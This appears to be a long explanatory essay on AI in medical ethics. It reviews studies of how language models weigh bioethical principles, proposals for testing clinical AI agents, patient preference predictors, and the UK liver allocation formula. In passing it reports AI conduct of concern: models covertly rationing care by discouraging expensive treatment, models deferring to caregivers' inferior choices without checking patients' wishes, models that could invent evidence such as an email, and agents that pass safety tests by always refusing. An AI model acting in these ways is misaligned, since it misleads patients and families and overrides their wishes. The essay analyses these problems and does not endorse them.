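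Each model was also very consistent. On about four-fifths of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least 90% of the time, including cases that divided the doctors. Rewording a case rarely changed the answer. Most models discussed the values on both sides before choosing, so a model that discusses autonomy well may still give it little weight.

These weights are less precise than they look. When other doctors relabelled the options, they agreed with each other only 59 per cent of the time, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle under the new labels. The comparison with the doctors changed less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest to them, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The study is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 differed from these doctors than that beneficence makes up two-thirds of its values.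 The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so other doctors might have set a different standard.

The results also apply only to the model versions tested. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its weight for autonomy was 12.0 per cent, about double that of GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation differed in six of the 50 cases. That was just enough to bring it within the doctors' range.

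### Rare diseases and the question of who decides

A team with some of the same members got a very different result. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases, who often face expensive treatments and little evidence. In one, a 35-year-old woman with worsening leg stiffness wants an experimental gene therapy. It has helped a few patients and permanently harmed almost as many.

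GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from medical databases, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them for realism. The models had to answer A or B, with no explanation. Among the cases where a given principle was at stake, the researchers measured how often each model chose the option that served it.

Every model favoured justice most, choosing it in between 57 per cent (Qwen3-14B) and 70 per cent (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the cases that involved it. The models mostly chose justice in the sense of equal distribution of resources. Zhao and colleagues define this partly as asking whether one patient's treatment is worth a disproportionate share of the budget, so it can count against the patients in the cases. They conclude that models neglect need, which goes somewhat further than their evidence because they report comparisons between justice and other principles, not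 between equal shares and need.

The answers also varied with who was making the decision. The researchers sorted the cases by whether a committee, a medical team or an individual had to decide, and analysed the answers of three GPT models. The odds of choosing the option that served autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team decided. For beneficence, the odds were 4.2 times as high for individuals and 3.5 times as high for medical teams. Across all 11 models, the choice was much more closely associated with the type of decision-maker than with which model answered.

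Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias" and worry that models simply reproduce what people expect of each kind of decision-maker. But they did not rule out a simpler explanation. Of the 357 GPT answers to cases involving justice, 324 concerned a committee. Models therefore had to choose between autonomy and justice mainly in committee cases, where they usually chose justice. In the other cases, the alternatives to autonomy were mostly principles that models chose less often than justice, so models could have chosen autonomy more often even if they ignored who was deciding.

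To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present the same case several times and change only the decision-maker. A change in the answers could be appropriate, because a committee allocating a budget should consider other patients, whereas a doctor advising one patient should mostly consider her. But it would be a fault if a hospital could get a different answer about the same patient merely by mentioning a committee.

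### Why the studies disagree

The three studies appear to contradict each other. In the rare-disease cases, every model put justice first and generally preferred autonomy to beneficence. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, only three of the 12 models put justice first, and 11 gave more weight to beneficence than to autonomy. The studies used mostly different models and also gave them different tasks.

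| | Hong and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Textbooks and published ethics cases | 50 cases from many fields of medicine | 208 rare-disease cases |
| Model's role | Answer an ethics question | A physician advising a patient | None given |
| Form of answer | Multiple choice or free text | Free text with a recommendation | One letter |
| What was measured | Correct answers and points covered | Weights that best explain the choices | How often each principle won |
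| Doctors' own answers for comparison | No | Yes, 25 doctors | No |

The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement about justice. Most of the rare-disease cases that raised justice were about committees allocating scarce resources, where many people would put justice first. Nobody can tell whether 70 per cent is unusual without doctors' answers to the same cases.

The difference over autonomy is harder to explain. Telling a model that it is a physician may make it more protective of the patient, and letting it reason in writing may lead it to a different answer than it would give if limited to a single letter. About 63 per cent of the rare-disease cases with an identifiable type of patient also involved someone deciding for another person, often a parent for a child. In such cases, an option labelled as respecting autonomy may mean deferring to a parent rather than to the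 patient.

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu and colleagues (2025) give an example of how much wording can matter. They asked Google's Gemini whether a surgeon could proceed with non-urgent surgery on a nine-year-old girl whose teacher had brought her to hospital. Gemini said yes, because the operation was in her interest. They then asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini said no, because her parents had not agreed. The second answer is better, but the new question had raised the issue of consent. A doctor who had overlooked that issue would probably have asked the first question.

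Both results about wording can be true. Chandak and colleagues reworded a case while keeping its facts and values the same, whereas the revised question about the girl drew attention to a different issue. A model can give consistent answers when a case is reworded and still depend on the user to mention what matters.

### Whose priorities a system should follow

Measuring how much weight a model gives each value is useful only if someone can say how much it should give. One possible standard is the average doctor's judgment, which Mugu and colleagues approximated with the majority opinion of five physicians on 44 cases about autonomy. Three models at first agreed with the majority on 22 to 27 cases, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts. The researchers measured this improvement on the same cases they had used to revise the prompts, so the gain might be smaller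 on new ones.

The average doctor is a poor standard for advising a particular patient, although it is a convenient target because researchers can measure it, and a model whose advice is far from every doctor's deserves investigation. If 15 of 25 doctors would recommend treatment A and 10 would recommend B, a model that matches the majority will recommend A every time, including to Martin. When one model advises many patients, this also affects the population as a whole. Making the model recommend B in 40 per cent of consultations would reproduce the doctors' disagreement, but Martin would then get the right advice only by luck.

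For a choice like his, the target should be the individual patient. The two treatments differ mainly in what they do to him, so his view of the trade-off should decide between them. A model would then need to change its advice when a patient's wishes change. There is some evidence that models do this, but not very reliably. Chandak and colleagues reversed value-laden details in their cases, such as which treatment the patient preferred, and three models departed from their usual recommendation 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when nothing had changed. Some of the remaining answers may have been right, since a patient's preference does not settle every dilemma. The researchers regard it as an open question how far models can adopt different priorities on request. (Predicting the wishes of a patient who can no longer express them is harder still.)

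The weight given to justice, however, should come from a public standard, such as a written policy on which treatments a health system will pay for, rather than from the patient. She has no particular duty to consider what else her insurer could buy with the money, and she cannot fairly decide how much other patients' claims should count against her own. Without a public standard, the matter is settled by a model's default that nobody chose. A patient who asks Grok 4 whether to try an expensive drug presumably wants advice about her own good. If the model discourages her partly for the sake of other patients, it is rationing care, and she should at least be told so.

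These targets can be combined. A health system would publish the limits on what it offers, and within those limits the model would rank treatments by the patient's own values. Comparing models with doctors would then help identify those with very unusual priorities. Some conflicts would remain, because someone must still decide when a treatment is too harmful to offer to a patient who wants it.

### Testing agents that act for clinicians

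That last conflict becomes more urgent if software can act on its own advice. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) discuss agents, AI systems that make clinical decisions with little or no real-time human supervision. They argue that developers and regulators must evaluate agents against all four principles before and after hospitals start using them.

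Their example is an imaginary 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer. Two courses of treatment have failed, and he wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. If the agent recommends palliative care instead, it gives too little weight to his autonomy. If it administers a third course and he dies of the side effects, then by their account it fails the tests of beneficence and non-maleficence. There is good reason to test for all of these principles, because an agent could pass a test of safety alone by always refusing, or a test of respect for patients' wishes alone by always agreeing.

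By these standards the agent fails whatever it does, but it is too quick to call the second outcome a failure. Whether treatment was a mistake depends on what the agent could have expected beforehand and how much this patient valued a small chance of more time, not on his death alone. Testers would need a more specific rule that states, for example, how small a benefit a patient may still choose to pursue at a given level of risk, and when a doctor must take over.

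Bisson and colleagues want AI agents to record the ethical trade-offs they considered, and to hand over to a named person when a decision is irreversible or very risky. They would give each patient a preference profile, based on advance directives and questionnaires and updated as circumstances change, which is close to what McDougall wanted from Watson. They also propose a shared international collection of test cases, training for hospital ethics committees, and supervised trials in real clinics. There is no evidence yet that these proposals work.

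The studies of language models suggest that testers could use such a collection by running the pancreatic cancer case many times, changing one detail at a time. The recommendation should be able to change when the patient wants comfort instead of more time, or when the expected benefit falls. It should stay the same when only the wording changes, or when someone mentions that a committee will read the file. An agent that failed either check would not be ready to treat patients without a doctor, even if it discussed the four principles well.

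## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Clinicians can follow a patient's values only if they know what those values are, and an unconscious patient cannot tell them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Rescuers restarted it, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

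In the United States, at least 70 per cent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. When a patient cannot decide, doctors should follow her advance directive if there is one. Otherwise they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should apply *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If too little is known about her wishes, the surrogate should choose what is best for her.

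*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Respect for autonomy supports the moral claim. Software might help with the factual question if it can predict the patient's decision more accurately than relatives do.

### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predicted patients' choices in imagined situations. One scenario described a patient who had spent months in a coma after a stroke, could not breathe without a machine and was unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart, and their surrogates separately predicted the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate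 pairs, surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not make predictions more accurate.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. A 1994 study among them found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's wishes with her.

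These scenarios test how well a surrogate knows what the patient says she would want, but they cannot establish what she would want once she was too ill to be asked. Surrogates may also do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and the medical facts are harder to follow.

A raw percentage can also make surrogates look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* covers 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Any predictor, human or not, should therefore have to do better than assuming each patient wants what most people want.

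### Predicting from what similar people want

A year after their review, the same researchers tested such a guess in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. The researchers think surrogates beat their usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery. For those, the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the outlook sounded bad, so the test was a little less strict than it appears.

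Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. It would start with a representative survey of 110 to 130 questions. Respondents would give their age, education, religion, state of health and experience of illness, and say whether they cared more about living longer or living well. They would then consider treatments, each described by the patient's mental state beforehand, the burden of treatment, the likely result, its probability and its duration.

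A statistical model would find which characteristics go with which choices. For example, it would estimate how likely a 57-year-old woman with a college education would be to want treatment if a head injury left her unconscious, with less than a 1 per cent chance of recovering her mental abilities. The doctor and the surrogate would still make the decision, but they would consult the model when they could not tell what the patient wanted or which treatment was best for her.

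### A model trained on one person

Earp's team, which includes Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller collection of texts by or about the patient. They list several possible sources for these texts, each with its own difficulty.

| Source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions | Few may concern serious illness, and people present themselves selectively online |
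| Her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | She must answer them while she is well, as with an advance directive |
| Games or experiments that make her choose between competing goods | The same, and the choices may feel unreal |
| Relatives' answers about her, collected after she loses capacity | They bring back the surrogates' mistakes |
| Surveys of the whole population, used to train the underlying model | They bring back predictions from group statistics |

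Medical records can be wrong about what patients want, even though they seem the most relevant source. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on those orders would often predict what the hospital had planned rather than what the patient wanted.

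The model would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how far to involve her family), and how strong and certain these preferences were. Earp and colleagues want use of the model to be voluntary. Ideally the patient would agree to it in advance and say which sources it could use. A surrogate with legal authority to decide would keep that authority, and could ignore the prediction unless the patient had left binding instructions.

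Relatives can already ask an ordinary language model for advice, but it may not prompt them to consider the patient's wishes. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), models advising caregivers of older people asked about the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in 2.4 per cent of replies when the caregiver expressed no preference. The share rose to 14.1 per cent when the caregiver favoured an inferior option.

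### What the first tests found

In the best published test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

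The comparison with partners is fair because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers. The researchers also say their models matched or beat typical surrogates in earlier studies, but this comparison is weaker evidence because those studies asked different questions. The result concerns a single decision, and the models were not language models tuned on anyone's writings.

Earp and his co-authors returned to the subject in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), when they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. They are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 volunteers, and they suggest that 85 per cent accuracy of this kind would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the researchers calculated the 85 per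 cent by dividing the simulations' accuracy by the rate at which volunteers repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If volunteers repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulations would have matched only 68 per cent. The main survey covered general social attitudes, not life support.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine), reports a higher figure, with 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. This system is a language model, but it learns by asking people who can still answer about structured scenarios. NUS Medicine now describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that helps them think through their choices. NUS Medicine gives no figure for relatives answering the same questions, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a surrogate.

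### Getting the answer right and respecting her reasons

Suppose S would have wanted the feeding to stop, and her doctors stop it because most women like her would want that. They have satisfied her preference, but it is less clear that they have respected her autonomy, since they did not base the decision on anything she said or valued.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin thinks group statistics are the wrong kind of basis for treatment decisions. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, he compares using the predictor to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of his race reoffend. He argues that a court should consider only what makes this offender likely to reoffend, and that a decision about resuscitation should likewise rest only on what would lead this patient to want or refuse it.

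Earp and his co-authors reply to a related objection, that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. A daughter might correctly report that her father would refuse a ventilator even if she didn't know why, and few people would accuse her of disrespecting him. This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor must understand reasons, but it does little to defend predictions based on group statistics, because the daughter's knowledge came from her father.

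A better reply is that a judge can set a sentence without using race, but S's doctors may have no better option than group statistics. If nobody knows what S wanted, they must still continue the feeding or stop it, and continuing by default reflects her reasons no better than following the statistics would. The court also uses the statistics against the offender, while the doctors are trying to do what S would want. Group statistics are therefore defensible as a last resort, but they should not replace evidence from the patient.

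How much a predictor can do for autonomy also depends on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty requires the patient to form and express her own decision, which neither software nor a surrogate can do for her. Authenticity requires only that the decision fit her preferences, so a more accurate prediction would help.

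Patients may also care who makes the decision and how. Someone might not want a hospital to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if it inferred them correctly. Not everyone wants relatives to decide, either. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* found that 33.9 per cent of patients who had not named a surrogate, and 21.8 per cent of those who had, wanted their doctors to decide. The simplest way to respect such preferences is to ask patients about them in advance, when asking which treatments they would want.

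It is also unclear what the software should predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save her life, although she wants to live. The team behind the personalised predictor now says it should follow her deeper values and recommend the drip. That seems right, but it makes the system harder to test. The accuracy studies compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a prediction that correctly discounted a patient's fear could be scored as an error.

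### Finding the patient's own words

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalising the predictor does not solve the problem of group statistics. If S once wrote to a friend about life in a vegetative state, her family should read the message itself. They would see when she wrote it, to whom and whether she was joking, details that fine-tuning can lose. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns learned from other people. Its answer may sound like S and lead her family to think it came from her.

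Some evidence supports the second half of this argument. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models vary less than people do and exaggerate majority opinions, which is a serious fault in a system meant to recognise an unusual patient. Sharadin adds that trivial changes in wording can change a model's answers, so two doctors asking about S might get different predictions.

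The first half is less convincing. Much of what people reveal about themselves is scattered, and a single message may not settle the matter. A hundred remarks about hating to depend on others might together be good evidence that S would refuse. A model could in principle weigh them better than a tired relative, though nobody has shown that one does.

Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's writings and show her family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they favour treatment. For a decision about life support, this is safer than predicting the patient's choice. Earp's team suggests that their predictor could also give reasons, such as an email in which a patient, writing to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. But a language model can invent an email, so the family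 would need to see the original anyway.

### When the predictor and the surrogate disagree

An invented case shows how doctors might combine a predictor's estimate with a relative's judgement. Helen is 72 and has been on a breathing machine since a severe stroke. A predictor estimates that 80 per cent of people like her would refuse to continue. Her son Paul says she would want to continue. Suppose that the predictor's estimate is accurate and that relatives are right 68 per cent of the time, whichever choice the patient would make. Among 1,000 patients like Helen, the results would be as follows.

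| | Would refuse | Would want to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative says she would refuse | 544 | 64 | 608 |
| Relative says she would continue | 256 | 136 | 392 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Paul's answer puts Helen among the 392 patients in the second row, of whom 136 would want to continue. This raises the chance that she would want to continue from 20 to 35 per cent, but she would still probably refuse. If the predictor had estimated that only 65 per cent of patients like Helen would refuse, Paul's answer would have made it slightly more likely than not that she wanted to continue.

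The result also depends on how Paul knows what Helen would want. If she told him last year that she would want every possible treatment, his report might be right 90 per cent of the time. The second row would then contain 80 patients who would refuse and 180 who would continue, and the chance that Helen wants to continue would be 69 per cent. Doctors should therefore ask a surrogate for his reasons, preferably before showing him a number he may find hard to contradict.

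The two possible mistakes are not equally bad, so a 65 per cent chance that Helen would refuse treatment is not enough to decide whether to stop it. Stopping would end the life of a woman who may want to live, while continuing might keep her alive against her wishes. With these odds, continuing is better if the first mistake is more than about 1.9 times as bad as the second. Death is also irreversible, whereas continuing for a fixed period gives the family time to look for better evidence.

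### Relief for families and the risk of a biased default

Beneficence also gives some reason to help the surrogates themselves. A review of 2,854 surrogates by Wendler and Rid, reported by HealthDay, found that making these decisions often causes distress lasting months and sometimes years. A prediction might reassure Paul that he was not deciding alone, but it might also make him feel that he had to defend his mother's wishes against a computer's prediction. Nobody yet knows which effect would be more common.

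Experienced surrogates seem open to using a patient preference predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 supported the idea, but they generally thought that surrogates should control how decisions are made, whatever the patient would have preferred. That view is hard to reconcile with substituted judgment, which gives surrogates authority so that they can carry out the patient's wishes. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

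Some of these surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. The first fear is reasonable because a hospital may save money whenever a model predicts that a patient would refuse treatment. A hospital's finance department should therefore have no part in choosing the model or its threshold for predicting refusal.

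*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain less information about the wishes of marginalised patients. The concern is plausible, although the study it cites, of the care-management score that used cost to measure need, was about bills and illness rather than wishes. The paper also reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust and cultural differences. A model that ignored this pattern would wrongly predict refusal for some of these patients, but one that relied on it could wrongly predict that an individual Black patient wanted treatment she would have refused. Developers would have to check accuracy within each group, and doctors would still have to look for evidence of what the individual patient wanted.

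Patients who have nobody to speak for them have the most to gain from a prediction. Sharadin (2019) discusses such a case in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*. The alternative for these patients may be a doctor's guess, and in several studies doctors were even less accurate than surrogates. But someone without close relatives may also have left few emails or records, and the prediction would then be based mainly on data about other people. The hospital should label the prediction that way, and should not decide whether to end life support on that basis alone.

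## A formula that ranks patients for donor livers

The Transplant Benefit Score is a formula that ranks adults waiting for a donor liver in the United Kingdom. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs, introduced it in March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. A patient's own wishes cannot settle who gets a liver in the way they can settle whether she stays on life support, because a liver given to one patient is unavailable to the others. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 781 people were on the waiting list on 31 March 2025, and about 70 per cent of those who join it for a non-emergency liver transplant receive one within two years.

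The score is a fixed statistical formula. Statisticians estimated its weights from past patients' records, and the weights stay the same until someone replaces them. It still automates allocation more fully than most systems that use newer AI. A nurse can ignore a sepsis alert and check whichever patient worries her, but a transplant surgeon who declines a liver for the top-ranked patient cannot give it to another patient in the same hospital instead.

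### How a liver reaches a patient

Before 2018, each transplant centre received the livers from its own region, and its doctors chose the patient, mainly by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules for livers from adults who have died of brain injury. The first offers go to "super-urgent" patients, who may have only days to live, and then to a few small groups, such as people who need several organs.

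If nobody in those groups takes the liver, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking the list of people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. From that list it leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, then ranks the rest by score, calculated to five decimal places. If it picks the other list, of people with "variant syndromes", it ranks them by waiting time. These are conditions, such as unbearable itching, that justify a transplant but are less likely to kill. The centre treating the top patient has 45 minutes to respond to the offer.

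Surgeons decline many offers. Between March 2018 and September 2025, 4,419 livers were offered to patients on the scored list, and centres transplanted 2,389 of them into the patients named, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Many of the rest went through a faster process in which centres choose the patient.

The formula also does not cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which make up about half of the supply. Regional centres still allocate these livers, usually to the patient in greatest need. These livers are roughly twice as likely to fail after transplant.

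### What the score calculates

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models built from the national transplant registry. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long she would survive after a transplant. The score combines them:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

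where both terms count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, blood tests and the size of any tumours, and six about the donor. Because the donor matters, a patient's score is different for every liver.

The designers stopped at five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. But patients usually live much longer than that after a transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* puts their life expectancy at 9.3 to 11.1 years, depending on how ill they were beforehand.

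An example with invented figures shows what the limit leaves out. Doreen, who is 66, would live one year without a transplant and nine years with one. Amir, who is 32, would live two and a half years without a transplant and thirty with one.

| Years counted | Doreen's gain | Amir's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 8 years | 7.5 years |
| 20 | 8 years | 17.5 years |
| No limit | 8 years | 27.5 years |

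With a five-year limit, the formula counts both Doreen and Amir as living five years after the operation. Their ranking then depends only on how soon each would die without a transplant, so Doreen comes first because she would die sooner. A ten-year limit would give the same order. Amir would come first only if the limit were more than ten and a half years, and predictions that far ahead are much less reliable.

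### Who gained and who lost by age

In 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that patients and doctors need to be able to understand the basis of such decisions. The next year, members of the same team ran the formula on data from 1,808 patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. They compared its results with UKELD, a measure of liver disease severity. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list. The table gives the median for each age group.

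| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high, although their livers were no worse. The score is meant to measure the benefit of a transplant, but almost all of the difference here reflects how soon patients were predicted to die without one. Predicted survival without a transplant differs by 598 days, while predicted survival with one differs by only 26.

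That would be a reasonable basis for allocation if the predictions were right, but there is some reason to doubt them. Doctors have long tried to transplant the sickest patients first, so the records may contain little evidence of how long a very ill young person survives without a new liver. The researchers warned of biases in the waiting-list data. They also found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

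In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make a stronger criticism, that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. The Edinburgh results suggest a slightly less severe problem, that many must become extremely ill first. Younger patients can also receive livers that the formula does not allocate, but these are riskier, and a 32-year-old needs a liver to last longer than a 66-year-old does.

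Waiting times also shifted against younger patients. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that the gap later grew to 156 days.

Older patients had a case for priority because they had been more likely to die while waiting. After the scheme redirected livers towards them, the death rate on the waiting list became about the same at every age. If older patients decline faster, a health service cannot give everyone both the same wait and the same chance of surviving it. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, as with the conflicting tests for the care-management score.

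### Liver cancer and the overall number of deaths

The first version of the formula also seems to have ranked people with liver cancer too low. NHS Blood and Transplant estimated new weights that, in a simulation, put cancer patients at the top of the ranking more often, which it described as "more equitable access". It began using new weights in October 2022. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking whether the adjustment for cancer had worked.

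A low rank for cancer patients may be justified. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American data, found that patients without cancer would probably gain more from the same livers, because the livers they already had worked less well than those of cancer patients. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, some cancer patients should wait longer. They can object to the formula's accuracy only if it underestimates how much they would gain.

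In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list as a whole fell significantly, and survival after transplant did not get worse. The later record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent.

The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list at the same time as it replaced doctors' choices with the score. Some of the early improvement may have come from sharing livers nationally, which a different formula would also allow.

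### What patients said and how the service replied

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) includes accounts that seven patient groups collected from people who had waited for a liver. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. One patient waited more than three years for a transplant at 39. By the second year, this patient was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa, and later had to restart a career from nothing. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had thought about suicide after a couple of years on the list.

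These accounts show how bad a long wait can be, but not that the formula caused each wait. A 46-year-old patient who could hardly sleep for itching was on the variant list, which goes by waiting time, and had a blood group that made a match harder to find. The score would not have helped this patient, and it does not account for such suffering because it counts only days alive, so a day of constant itching adds as much to it as a day of good health.

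NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. In the year before the BBC's report, 69 people died before they could get a liver. Any rule would leave some people waiting when there are too few livers, so NHS Blood and Transplant has a fair case for having a rule. Its case for this rule is weaker, because a different one might save as many lives while making younger patients wait less.

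### What each criterion would recommend

The British Liver Trust explains that the designers considered three goals. Allocation by need gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. Allocation by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest after the transplant. Allocation by benefit gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most life-years across the population. The scheme therefore adopted allocation by benefit.

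The scheme mostly ignores waiting time, because it did not help to meet any of the three goals. If Amir has waited 18 months and Doreen two months, the difference has little effect on their ranking. Another possible criterion is lifetime fairness, which gives priority to patients who have lived the fewest years.

| Criterion | Doreen | Amir | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need (years left without a transplant) | 1 | 2.5 | Doreen |
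| Utility (years after a transplant) | 9 | 30 | Amir |
| Benefit within five years | 4 | 2.5 | Doreen |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 8 | 27.5 | Amir |
| Lifetime fairness (age now) | 66 | 32 | Amir |
| Waiting time (months) | 2 | 18 | Amir |

For a population, beneficence favours the rule that gains the most years of life in total. The five-year score is not that rule here, because it gives up 27.5 years to gain 8. Some of the complaint about age is therefore that the formula may fall short of its own aim, rather than that it is unjust.

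Beneficence and justice conflict more clearly if Amir has a second illness and would live only eight years after a transplant. He would then gain 5.5 years to Doreen's 8, so beneficence favours her even without a time limit. Lifetime fairness still favours him, because he would otherwise die at 34. A service that chose him would accept a smaller total gain to give a little more life to someone who has had half as much as Doreen.

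Doreen also has a good argument, which the table leaves out. Amir can wait for a transplant and she cannot, so passing him over now does not mean he will never get one. Suppose that each year one suitable liver arrives and a new patient just like Doreen joins the list. If Amir declines as predicted, his score will rise from 2.5 years to 3.5 after one year and 4.5 after two, when he will outrank the newcomer and get a liver. By then, two patients who would otherwise have died will have received transplants.

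But Amir gets priority after two years of worsening illness, when he has six months to live and may be too sick for surgery. The argument also assumes that his blood tests will show his decline. Someone whose disease causes exhaustion and infections without changing the test results much could stay in the middle of the ranking for years. Need is a sound reason for putting Doreen first, provided the service measures Amir's need properly and limits how long he can be passed over.

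Most countries rank patients mainly by urgency. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives as one reason that survival after treatment is difficult to predict with confidence. An urgency score is also fairly easy for a doctor to explain to a patient. If the British benefit score mostly measures urgency anyway, it is more complex than an urgency score but provides little of the intended improvement.

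### Changes and the 2025 review

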